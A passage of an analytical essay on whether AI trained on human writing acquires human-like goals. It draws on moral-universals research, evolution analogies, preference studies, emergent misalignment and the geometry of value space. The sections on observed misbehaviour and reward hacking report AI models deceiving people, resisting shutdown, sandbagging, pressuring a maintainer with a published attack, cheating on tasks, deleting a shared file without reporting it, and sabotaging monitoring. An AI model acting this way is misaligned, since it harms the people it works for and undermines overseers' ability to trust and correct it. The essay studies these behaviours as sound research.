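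In one apparent exception, people admired a kind of stealing. Whitehouse explains in *Inheritance*, in a passage quoted by Vridar's *Universals of Morality (without God)* (2024), that this kind of theft was a courageous assertion of dominance, so bravery had taken priority over property. That may be right, but if bravery and respect for property are both forms of cooperation, the theory fits a society that admires theft as well as one that condemns it.

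Societies that agree on such general values can still disagree about what to do. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which all 10 of the foraging societies examined approved of helping relatives, but only 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge. In another survey, 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a family group legitimate, and 38 of those considered it a duty. A man whose brother has been murdered might have to kill the murderer in one society and would be a criminal for doing so in another, though both value family and reciprocity.

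The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has studied a wider range of values, including pleasure, security, tradition and power. In *Basic Human Values*, he identified ten that he believes people in all cultures recognise, and he later divided them into nineteen. His theory arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and those on opposite sides conflict. For example, power conflicts with universalism, which is concern for the welfare of everyone.

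Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested this with a questionnaire in 32 language versions, which 53,472 people completed. Respondents read short descriptions of people and judged how similar each person was to them. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Schwartz and Cieciuch then used a statistical method to map the values, placing those that drew similar answers close together. The 19 values appeared around a circle in exactly the order the theory predicted.

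Schwartz (2022) concludes that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conserving what they have, and between their own advancement and concern for others. Cultures can share these conflicts but prefer different sides. The study used a questionnaire, which can detect only the values it asks about, so it would probably have missed a value that occurred in only one culture.

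All of these subjects belong to one species, with common ancestors and very similar brains. They might agree because every intelligent social creature would reach the same values, or just because they inherited the same dispositions. Eyes have evolved independently more than forty times, which is a good reason to expect them on other planets with light and animals, but human morality gives us only one example. A 2024 follow-up listed among the University of Oxford lab's publications used machine reading to cover 256 societies, but adding more human societies cannot show which explanation is right.

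### Curiosity and boredom

Another way to test for convergence is to ask whether an intelligent agent could manage without an obviously useful human motive, such as curiosity. Arbital's cube-maker could study science just to make more cubes, but it would still need some way to decide what was worth studying. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an agent could make that choice without enjoying discovery or wanting knowledge for its own sake.

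Their argument relies on a standard problem in decision theory, in which an agent has to choose between levers that pay different rewards. Suppose one lever always pays 5. The agent has never tried the other, which has a 0.2 probability of being a good lever that pays 10 every time and otherwise pays nothing. The agent has N pulls left. If it stays with the lever it knows, it gets 5N. If it tries the new lever once, it can continue with it if it pays and go back to the old one if it doesn't. On average it then gets

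0.2 × 10N + 0.8 × 5(N − 1) = 6N − 4.

This is N − 4 more than it would get from the old lever alone, so trying the new one is worthwhile if N is greater than 4. On average, the agent gains 96 with 100 pulls left and loses 3 with only one left. An agent that makes this calculation will explore while it has time to benefit from what it learns and then stop, without needing to feel curious.

Outside textbook problems, an agent is not given the probabilities of different outcomes. Someone might dig up an odd-looking patch of ground out of curiosity and find buried treasure, and it is hard to see how they could have calculated beforehand that digging was worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a mind could notice how often investigating odd things had been useful and set aside some time for it. It might always look into a strange squawking in the bathroom, but examine discoloured soil only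 when that took little effort. They add that human curiosity is far from ideal, since the mathematics of lightning often bores students, though it is much more useful than stories about Thor.

This is a good argument that curiosity isn't necessary, but a system could still be likely to have it. Estimating the value of every possible investigation takes a lot of computation, and a general liking for unfamiliar things is a substitute that takes much less. Programmers have given some game-playing systems an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations because the systems explored too little without it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models may end up wanting some useful things for their own sake, as humans did.

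Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a drive like curiosity might later replace it with a more efficient calculation. The AI has a reason to do this if curiosity is only a habit that serves its other goals. But if the AI wants discovery for its own sake, it would expect to make fewer discoveries after the change, and by their own reasoning it should refuse.

For the same reason, they argue, a machine that wants only titanium cubes would not adopt curiosity for the pleasure of it, even if it knew it would never want to change back. They compare this to offering someone a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to go somewhere, such as the shops, and the pill would not help them get there. It might even stop them from going, because they could spend their time opening and closing the door instead.

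Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and that this desire is quite specific. Nobody wants to stop breathing because it is repetitive, but most people would hate to play one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Aliens might evolve a kind of boredom that a new shade of colour could relieve. Others might need so much variety that after seeing one day of one human's life, they would feel no need to see the rest of our civilization.

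A paperclip-maker would need neither kind. It would look for better ways to make paperclips as long as the expected improvement was worth the effort, and then use the best one forever. Yudkowsky wonders whether people similarly become more tolerant of repetition with age because they have less time left to use what they discover.

One reader asked whether this was a human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since many people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year. Another said that some people still enjoy Mario Kart after playing it thousands of times. If they are right, humans vary a good deal in their taste for novelty, even though they all need to explore. That makes it harder to believe that every intelligent mind would share any particular version of that taste.

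### Evolution as a guide to AI training

Writers have drawn both reassuring and alarming conclusions about AI from this account of human motives. Heylighen's conclusion is reassuring. He thinks people want power because their ancestors competed for scarce resources, whereas developers and users select AI systems for being useful. He therefore expects AI to be submissive and inclined to flatter people, with no desire to dominate them. This is a good reason not to expect AI to want power for its own sake. But an agent can also seek power as a means to other goals, just as people who don't care about money still need it to pay the rent.

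Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured only genetic fitness but produced creatures that want many other things. Developers also select for something, such as replies that earn a high reward, and may end up with a system that wants whatever happened to go along with reward during training. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes a hypothetical AI with 200 strange desires. One is for computer code that uses memory elegantly, which once helped the AI achieve another goal and which it now wants for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such goals likely, not just possible.

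Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training because it works on two levels. Selection changes the genes that build a brain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime under its own system of rewards. If a brain makes two adjustments a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion for each step of selection, and selection cannot intervene if the brain starts learning the wrong things. AI training has one main level, on which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights directly. To repeat evolution's result, Pope argues, developers would have to create a second learner inside their system, leave human values out of its objective, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

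Pope compares this to a car company whose cars sometimes explode. Other manufacturers worry until they find out that the company uses landmines as hubcaps. Since they never planned to do that, they can learn almost nothing about their own cars from the accidents.

He also objects to the idea that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then released them into the modern one. Someone born today has learned from modern surroundings since birth, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs than one system that behaved differently when its environment changed.

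Pope's argument is convincing for desires that people learn, such as a taste for a particular brand of chocolate, but less so for the liking for sweetness that makes the chocolate rewarding. Babies are born with that liking, which selection shaped in ancestral conditions and which now responds to sucralose. Language models may also fit the pattern better than people do. As Heylighen points out, their weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model learns in one setting and then works in another. Pope's argument still shows that we can't infer from human evolution how badly this will go, and we would have to study AI systems to find out.

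In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points to another difference between human evolution and AI training. Selection could not have made early humans want genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns early in its development, from human writing, what people mean by "honesty", "helpfulness" and "harmlessness". Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that its motives will involve these concepts. He adds that people who treat an AI's strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence of alien motives should also count its good behaviour in such situations as evidence against alien motives.

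Carlsmith accepts that one can understand a concept without caring about it. People have had the concept of genetic fitness for decades, and hardly anyone has tried to maximize it. But they learned about it after their other desires were in place, whereas a language model learns about honesty before its developers begin to train the Assistant. That training can at least build on the model's concept of honesty. Evolution could not do the same with fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it.

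However, a model that knows what honesty is probably also knows what it is to tell listeners what they want to hear. If developers reward replies that seem honest to raters, a model that tries to please the raters will get the same reward as an honest one when they judge correctly, and more when they are wrong. Training could then produce a liking for approval rather than for honesty, much as evolution produced a liking for sweetness rather than for nourishment. Carlsmith thinks the motives of AIs built with current techniques will probably remain strange in important ways, though he is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares that this would make them disastrous.

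## Whether AI trained on human writing acquires human-like goals

In 2012, Bostrom predicted that an AI that counts sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This looks much less plausible for language models. A developer can get a passable, patient maths tutor by describing one in a sentence, because the model has learned from many patient explanations. A network whose only goal was to count sand would probably now be harder to make.

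But a model could behave like a patient tutor without wanting what such a tutor wants. Suppose a model keeps bringing conversations round to recycling. If recycling is one of its final goals, it should look for new ways to promote it when the old ones fail, whichever character it is playing. If it has only picked up a habit in training, it will mention recycling even where this achieves nothing. And if it is playing an environmentalist, it will stop when a user asks for a different character. (A character can have final goals too, so a role can still be dangerous while the model is playing it.)

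### What a model might learn from human texts

Heylighen thinks language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model writes by choosing likely continuations, and most authors write things their readers will find acceptable. If a prompt begins "Killing innocent people is", the model will probably continue with "morally wrong" or "evil", and almost certainly won't continue with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen concludes that a language model does not separate knowledge from values, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to it. He credits it with "acquired preferences" but not with "inherent values" like an animal's, because it has no body to keep alive, takes its goals from its users and does nothing between requests.

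This account leaves out much of what people write. A model has to predict thrillers and propaganda as well as textbooks, and if the prompt begins "The murderer told the court that killing innocent people was", the likely continuations are different. Crime novels are full of criminal plans, though Heylighen considers it highly unlikely that the training texts include such plans. Pre-training therefore seems to teach a model what many kinds of people would say and want, without making it one of them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should treat a model as a diverse population, not as a single person with a fixed character. On its account, the values a model expresses depend on what it learned in training, the situation and how it reasons before it answers.

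According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave a model with a tangle of alien drives, even if the model has learned from human writing what people value.

Both sides can agree that a language model understands human values. They disagree about what it will do when the behaviour rewarded in training is no longer what people want. Heylighen expects the values in its training texts to keep guiding it, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to pursue whatever was correlated with reward.

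### The misbehaviour people have seen

By November 2025, AI models had deceived people, resisted being shut down and deliberately done badly on tests. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, thought they had mostly done so for reasons a person could recognise. He thought some were trying to be helpful or prevent harm, some had taken on a different human-like character, and others were trying to finish the task. A few might have come to want power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a really strange goal, but he warned that this could change fast.

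Some incidents since then fit his description. Anthropic (2026) reports that after the maintainer of a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. The largest category is overeagerness, with 43.4 per cent of the complaints, but "other misalignment" is almost as large and could cover nearly anything. Nobody has verified these complaints. Users can report only what they notice, and an agent with a strange goal might do ordinary work until it had a chance to pursue that goal.

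A model's own explanation of its motives is even weaker evidence. The model learned to explain itself from human writing, so its explanation would probably sound human whatever caused the behaviour.

Carlsmith also notes that researchers who look inside models often find representations they can understand, though he concedes that researchers may be more likely to notice the ones that make sense to them. He rejects the argument that a model must be alien because its behaviour comes from a tangle of mechanisms, since human behaviour does too. He prefers to compare how people and models behave overall. Image-recognition systems, for example, make some mistakes that no person would make, but are still reliable enough for practical use.

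Carlsmith's main evidence on the other side is a set of transcripts of models' private reasoning, published by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in a study of scheming. The transcripts gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of a "strange, alien mind", although he considers it an open question how to interpret them. Strange wording needn't mean strange goals, since people's private notes can also be unreadable to others, and a model's odd phrases may just be a habit of expression. He still thinks it quite plausible that we would find current models' motives alien if we really understood how they make decisions, and that the models would act strangely in many realistic situations nobody has yet observed.

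### Whether models have consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety, was the largest early attempt to measure language models' preferences. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

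They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a horse 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. When one set of numbers predicts choices that the researchers did not use to calculate it, the choices follow a ranking.

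The predictions improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes, whereas tossing a coin for each choice would produce them a quarter of the time. The larger models also rated a situation more highly if it was likely to lead to a good result, as an agent with instrumental goals would. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

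Some of these findings support Heylighen. Larger models agreed with one another more than smaller ones did, even across model families, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. The models also shared the human weakness of discounting the near future steeply and the distant future much less. But some of their preferences would shock most of the people who wrote the training texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked outright, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

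These exchange rates come from fitted curves in which the utility of saving N lives is

U(N) = *a* × ln N + *b*,

with different values of *a* and *b* for each country. On such a curve, going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds no more utility than going from 1 to 10. That is a poor way to value lives, though people who give to charity are often just as insensitive to numbers.

Critics doubt that the preferences are as consistent as this suggests. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tested models on moral questions phrased in many ways and found inconsistencies that a single phrasing hides. Mazeika and colleagues knew that answers vary with the framing, so they averaged across framings. Averaging makes sense if a model has a preference and expresses it unreliably, but it would also produce a single number for a model with no settled preference.

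Ajayi and colleagues designed a test that is harder to pass through averaging. If a model would rather save a village library than build a bus shelter, it should also prefer saving the library and its archive to building the shelter. The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking these, they kept 100 sets of seven versions and compared each version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. For each pairing of a set with another outcome, a model passed if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

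OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 58.6 per cent when it could reason first. A smaller version of the same model did better, with 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. The test is strict, since a model fails if its rate of choosing the outcome drops from 50 to 48 per cent at a single step. If the seven rates were all different and came in random order, only one sequence in 5,040 would pass. Ties do occur, and they make passing easier. Both studies are therefore compatible with models that have a rough ranking of outcomes but no exact one. If so, the finding that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries unequally is more trustworthy than the figure of ten to one.

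### Whether the preferences move models to act

People can have consistent preferences without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They first measured seven models' preferences on questions such as which nationality's lives to save and which policies to adopt. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, so the models were as consistent as the earlier work would suggest.

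The models then wrote essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition and promised that, if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either near the top or near the bottom. A panel of other models compared the results without knowing which outcome each piece was written for. Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

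Some prompts improved the models' work. Work produced under an instruction stressing the importance of doing well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. When a model was told that it was a "world-class" essayist or translator, instead of a "skilled" one, its work won 61.2 per cent. This suggests that describing a role affects a model's work more than offering it something it supposedly wants.

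However, when success would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no cause. So an aversion to harm did affect their work, even without an instruction to do worse. The main result may also reflect professional standards. Developers train models to behave like good professionals, and a good human translator would not work less carefully because the sponsor planned to fund the second-best charity. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is good evidence against a strong final goal of saving one nationality before another, since a model with that goal would have tried to win, but it is weaker evidence that models have no preferences at all.

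Choices with consequences may reveal more about a model's preferences than questionnaires do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences predicted the models' actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. *Value Leakage* (2026) argues that a model's own values silently shape its answers to other people's questions. This influence could be a habit, like a doctor's habit of always mentioning exercise, and need not mean that the model plans to bring anything about.

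### What models value in ordinary conversations

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model behaves with real users. The researchers took 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept about 308,000 in which the answer was partly a matter of judgement. A Claude model identified the values in each reply, which gave the researchers a list of 3,307.

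The most common values Claude expressed were those of a competent professional, such as helpfulness, clarity and transparency. Others depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and accuracy when they asked about disputed historical events. It strongly supported the user's values in about 28 per cent of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent. A few replies displayed values such as dominance and amorality, and the researchers suspected that users had tricked Claude out of its usual character in those cases.

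We would expect all this from a model playing a role well. The values are human, they suit the occasion, and they can change when a user manages to change the character. Conversations with users can't show whether the model would hold the same values outside the role, just as a waiter's courtesy to customers can't show whether he is courteous at home. Another weakness of the study is that a Claude model did the classifying, and it might describe another Claude model's replies in the flattering terms that both had learned.

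### A narrow lesson that changed the whole character

A clearer test is to change one thing a model does and see what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. Nothing in the examples concerned politics or ethics. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it wished for or whom it would invite to dinner. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the answers praised Nazis or proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

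The researchers repeated the training with the same flawed code, but this time the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. This version of the model stayed well behaved, so the flawed code itself did not cause the change. The change seems to have depended on what the code implied about an assistant that would hand it over without a warning. A model that has learned about many kinds of people can fit the examples by becoming more like a malicious person, who has other unpleasant opinions too.

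This looks like a change of role, since the new character was familiar from history and films and appeared inconsistently. Most of the model's answers were normal, even on the questions that showed the effect most clearly. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity inside such models that they associated with a "toxic persona", and a few hundred good examples were enough to restore the usual character. But the training had changed the model's default character without anyone asking it to play a villain, and a user could not have known this from the examples.

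Developers have also produced the effect by accident. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed helped more. Rogero says the reason is poorly understood. One possible explanation is that someone who bends the rules with permission isn't a cheat, so the model had no reason to take on the rest of a cheat's character.

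These results provide evidence for both sides of the dispute about human writing. The characters came from the texts, as Heylighen would expect, but the texts did not determine which character the model would play.

### Strange things that training rewards

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the claim that training rewards things nobody meant to reward. Developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from people's judgements to score replies, and train the language model to produce replies with high scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten reward models. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", each model scored every possible answer that was a single token, meaning a word or part of a word.

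The reward models' scores differed considerably, though their developers had trained them for similar purposes. The models tended to overvalue common words, and their scores depended on how the researchers framed the question. Some also gave low scores to words for certain groups of people, perhaps because training against offensive replies had lowered the scores of the words themselves. In a 2026 follow-up, members of the same group found that reward models built on Meta's Llama models favoured words about independence and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words about warmth and relationships. The difference remained when the later training was identical, so pre-training does instil some values, but these can vary between models.

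A reward model's scores show the direction in which training would push an agent that learned from it. They don't show a final goal or a role, because a reward model isn't an agent. Even that direction is uncertain, because the reward models were trained to score whole replies, and single words are unusual inputs for them.

In 2026 OpenAI traced one such push, which had led its models to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had offered users a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal used to train it unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. OpenAI then used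 some of those outputs to train further models, and the habit spread.

The models' mentions of goblins were a habit. If they had only been part of a role, they would have ended with the "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI retired in March 2026. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, because GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. Nothing suggests that mentioning goblins was a final goal either. The models did it when they were writing anyway, and there is no report of one going out of its way to bring more goblins into a conversation. The habit is a good small example of the process that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but it cannot show that the same process will produce final goals in more capable systems, as they expect.

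### Whether mistakes look like the pursuit of a goal

A model pursuing a mistaken final goal should make consistent mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* measured how much of a model's error comes from random variation rather than consistent bias, and found that this share grows as models reason for longer or take more actions. Larger models' mistakes were more consistent than smaller models' on easy tasks, but often no more consistent, and sometimes less so, on the hardest ones. The paper therefore predicts that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

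However, the share of error that comes from variance can mislead, because it doesn't show how much error there is. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.03, so variance makes up a quarter of its error. An improved model might have a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.02. Its total error is three quarters lower, but variance now makes up two thirds of it. Judged by that share, the improved model looks more erratic, even though its answers are more accurate and vary less.

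Scattered mistakes don't rule out a goal, either. A weak chess player blunders in many different ways while wanting to win every game. Most of the tasks in the study had correct answers that the model had no evident reason to avoid. Such tasks could reveal a consistent misunderstanding, but a model with a strange final goal would have had little opportunity to pursue it. The results are better evidence about how reliably models carry out long tasks than about what goals they have.

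### How much shared human writing settles

Some failures recur too often to be accidents. One is what developers call reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what the task was for. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent.

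The models' cheating rates differ widely, even within one company, though all of them learned from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it probably the same. If that writing determined what a model does when it could cheat, the rates should be close together. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent, and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent (plausible range 1.2 to 7.8). The estimates are rough, so small differences mean little, but chance can't explain a gap of 62 points.

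Post-training is the most likely cause, though the models also differ in size and ability. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each study had one family of models as an exception. Rogero also cites a third study, in which more capable models cheated less.

The models that cheat don't seem to misunderstand what people want. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero reproduces, models cheated on 80 per cent of attempts at a task. When METR asked them to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, they cheated on 95 per cent. The British government's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cybersecurity tasks. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when the institute questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit cheating, and described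 what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

This might mean that the models have acquired a final goal of scoring well. The best evidence for that is an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Rogero describes. They trained the model o3 on information about what its users and developers preferred and what its grading program rewarded. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so increasingly as its training went on. It changed its behaviour to suit new information about the grader, as an agent pursuing a goal would, rather than only repeating what had worked before. Any student could understand the goal of getting high scores, but it is harder to tell whether o3 wanted them for their own sake, just as someone watching the woman buy saws could not tell that she only wanted a table.

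Much of the cheating by AI agents looks like imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

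Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", though an agent that wanted its work accepted would have much less reason to copy a failed cheat than a successful one. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to look at, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again. This suggests that they had picked up a habit from their colleagues, as people do. But copying doesn't explain why 32 per cent of the agents that had never seen anyone else's work cheated on the same problem.

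## How small a part of the range human values occupy

Every agent in these experiments learned from human writing, so their behaviour is a poor guide to possible goals in general. The claim that human values occupy only a tiny part of the range of possible goals has no meaning until someone chooses a way to measure the range. Writers on AI risk often make this claim, and some of them infer from it that an advanced AI will probably have different goals. As a comparison, cookery might make up 2 per cent of a public library's titles, 4 per cent of its copies and 10 per cent of its loans. All three figures could be correct, but only the share of loans would help you guess what the next person in the queue is borrowing.

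### Equal weight for every goal

The simplest measure gives every goal the same weight. Suppose there are only ten possible outcomes, and a goal is a ranking of them with no ties. There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 such rankings. Suppose nearly all humans like five of the outcomes and dislike the other five, though they disagree about the order within each group. We could then call a ranking roughly human if it puts the five good outcomes above the five bad ones. Each group can be ordered in 120 ways, so 120 × 120 = 14,400 rankings are roughly human, or one in 252. With ten good outcomes and ten bad ones, the share falls to one in 184,756.

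Unlike a ranking, a utility function includes how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. A utility function over n outcomes is a list of n numbers. Adding the same amount to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, doesn't change the agent's choices, just as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change how warm it is. If we treat utility functions that differ only in these ways as the same, each one (apart from complete indifference) corresponds to a direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions.

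The angle between two agents' directions shows how far they agree. At 0 degrees their preferences are the same, and at 180 degrees they are exactly opposite. At 90 degrees, knowing one agent's preferences doesn't help predict the other's. An angle of 60 degrees means a correlation of 0.5 between their utilities, so their preferences resemble each other fairly loosely.

With three outcomes, the directions form a circle. Those within 60 degrees of a given direction fill 120 of the 360 degrees, so a third of all goals would count as roughly human. With four outcomes, the directions form the surface of a ball, and the share is a quarter. With 1,001 outcomes, and therefore 1,000 dimensions, the share is below e⁻¹²⁵, or about 5 in 10⁵⁵.

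The share falls sharply because two agents have to agree about many things at once. Unrelated agents can easily agree about three outcomes by luck, just as three coin tosses can all come up heads. Over a thousand outcomes, the agreements and disagreements nearly cancel out, and the typical correlation is only about 0.03 in either direction. Reaching 0.5 would take luck like getting 750 heads in 1,000 tosses.

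*Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) gives a geometrical version of this explanation. Imagine cutting a sphere of radius 1 into slices at right angles to the chosen direction. The slice at height *t* above the middle has a radius of √(1 − *t*²), and in N dimensions its size depends on roughly the Nth power of that radius. Compared with the middle slice, its size is therefore about

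e to the power (−N × *t*² / 2).

Directions 60 degrees from the chosen one lie at *t* = 1/2, where the radius is 0.87. In three dimensions, that slice is 87 per cent as long as the middle one. In 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives a ratio of e⁻¹²⁵. Andrews (2010), in *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry*, gives a bound for the whole region within a given angle, which is about e⁻¹³⁷ for 60 degrees.

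However, the calculation gives the same answer for every goal. Goals that resemble a paperclip-maker's, or the opposite of ours, are exactly as rare as goals that resemble ours. Most goals on this measure are rankings with no pattern, such as one that places the 412th outcome above the 413th for no reason that applies to any other pair.

How small a part human values occupy also depends on how finely we describe the world. We could divide "a good dinner with friends" into a thousand outcomes according to the position of the salt. Hardly any human would care which of them happened, but a randomly chosen utility function would rank them all. Human values would then look much rarer among possible utility functions, even though they hadn't changed.

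The goals on an infinite list cannot all have equal weight. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), each item on such a list would have to get a weight of zero, and the weights would then add up to zero instead of one.

### More weight for shorter descriptions

Another measure gives more weight to goals that take less to describe. The length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies a goal is called the goal's Kolmogorov complexity. A common rule halves the weight for each extra bit, so a goal whose shortest program has L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. A goal of 100 bits gets about a million times the weight of a goal of 120 bits. Simple goals therefore get most of the weight. Goals that are mostly noise get almost none, because a list of a thousand unrelated numbers has no short description. Human values get a large weight only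 if they can be described briefly.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that human values don't reduce to a single value. It quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People often try to reduce such lists to one item, for example by suggesting that freedom is valuable only because it makes people happier. But an agent that cared about happiness and not freedom, and had the power to do as it liked, would dispense with freedom and produce a huge number of brains set permanently to maximum happiness.

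The entry also gives a hypothetical example in which someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine. The machine first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The person explaining says that human relationships should be real, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

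Even someone who thinks that only pleasure matters, and so considers most of this unnecessary, would have to tell the machine what counts as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a happy mind are twice as good as one, and whether a program feels more pleasure when it stores a larger number as its reward.

Arbital also argues that most long strings of bits have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Of all strings of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Arbital concludes that attempts to reduce human value to a simple rule will probably fail. This argument is weaker than the examples, because human values are not a random string. The digits of π show no obvious pattern, yet a short program can print as many of them as you like.

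A fairly short program might be able to find human values by simulating whole evolutionary histories until one of them produced creatures like us. Arbital excludes this program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. Those are good reasons not to run it, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length, so the program would still count as a short description. The examples therefore support only the weaker claim that nobody has a short description of human values that developers could use.

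If human values have no simple core, a machine might find it harder to learn what is good than what is true. According to Arbital, finding the truth does have a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes could therefore later discover general relativity. If values lack such a core, a machine could behave well in every situation its developers tested and still not have learned enough to behave well in a new one.

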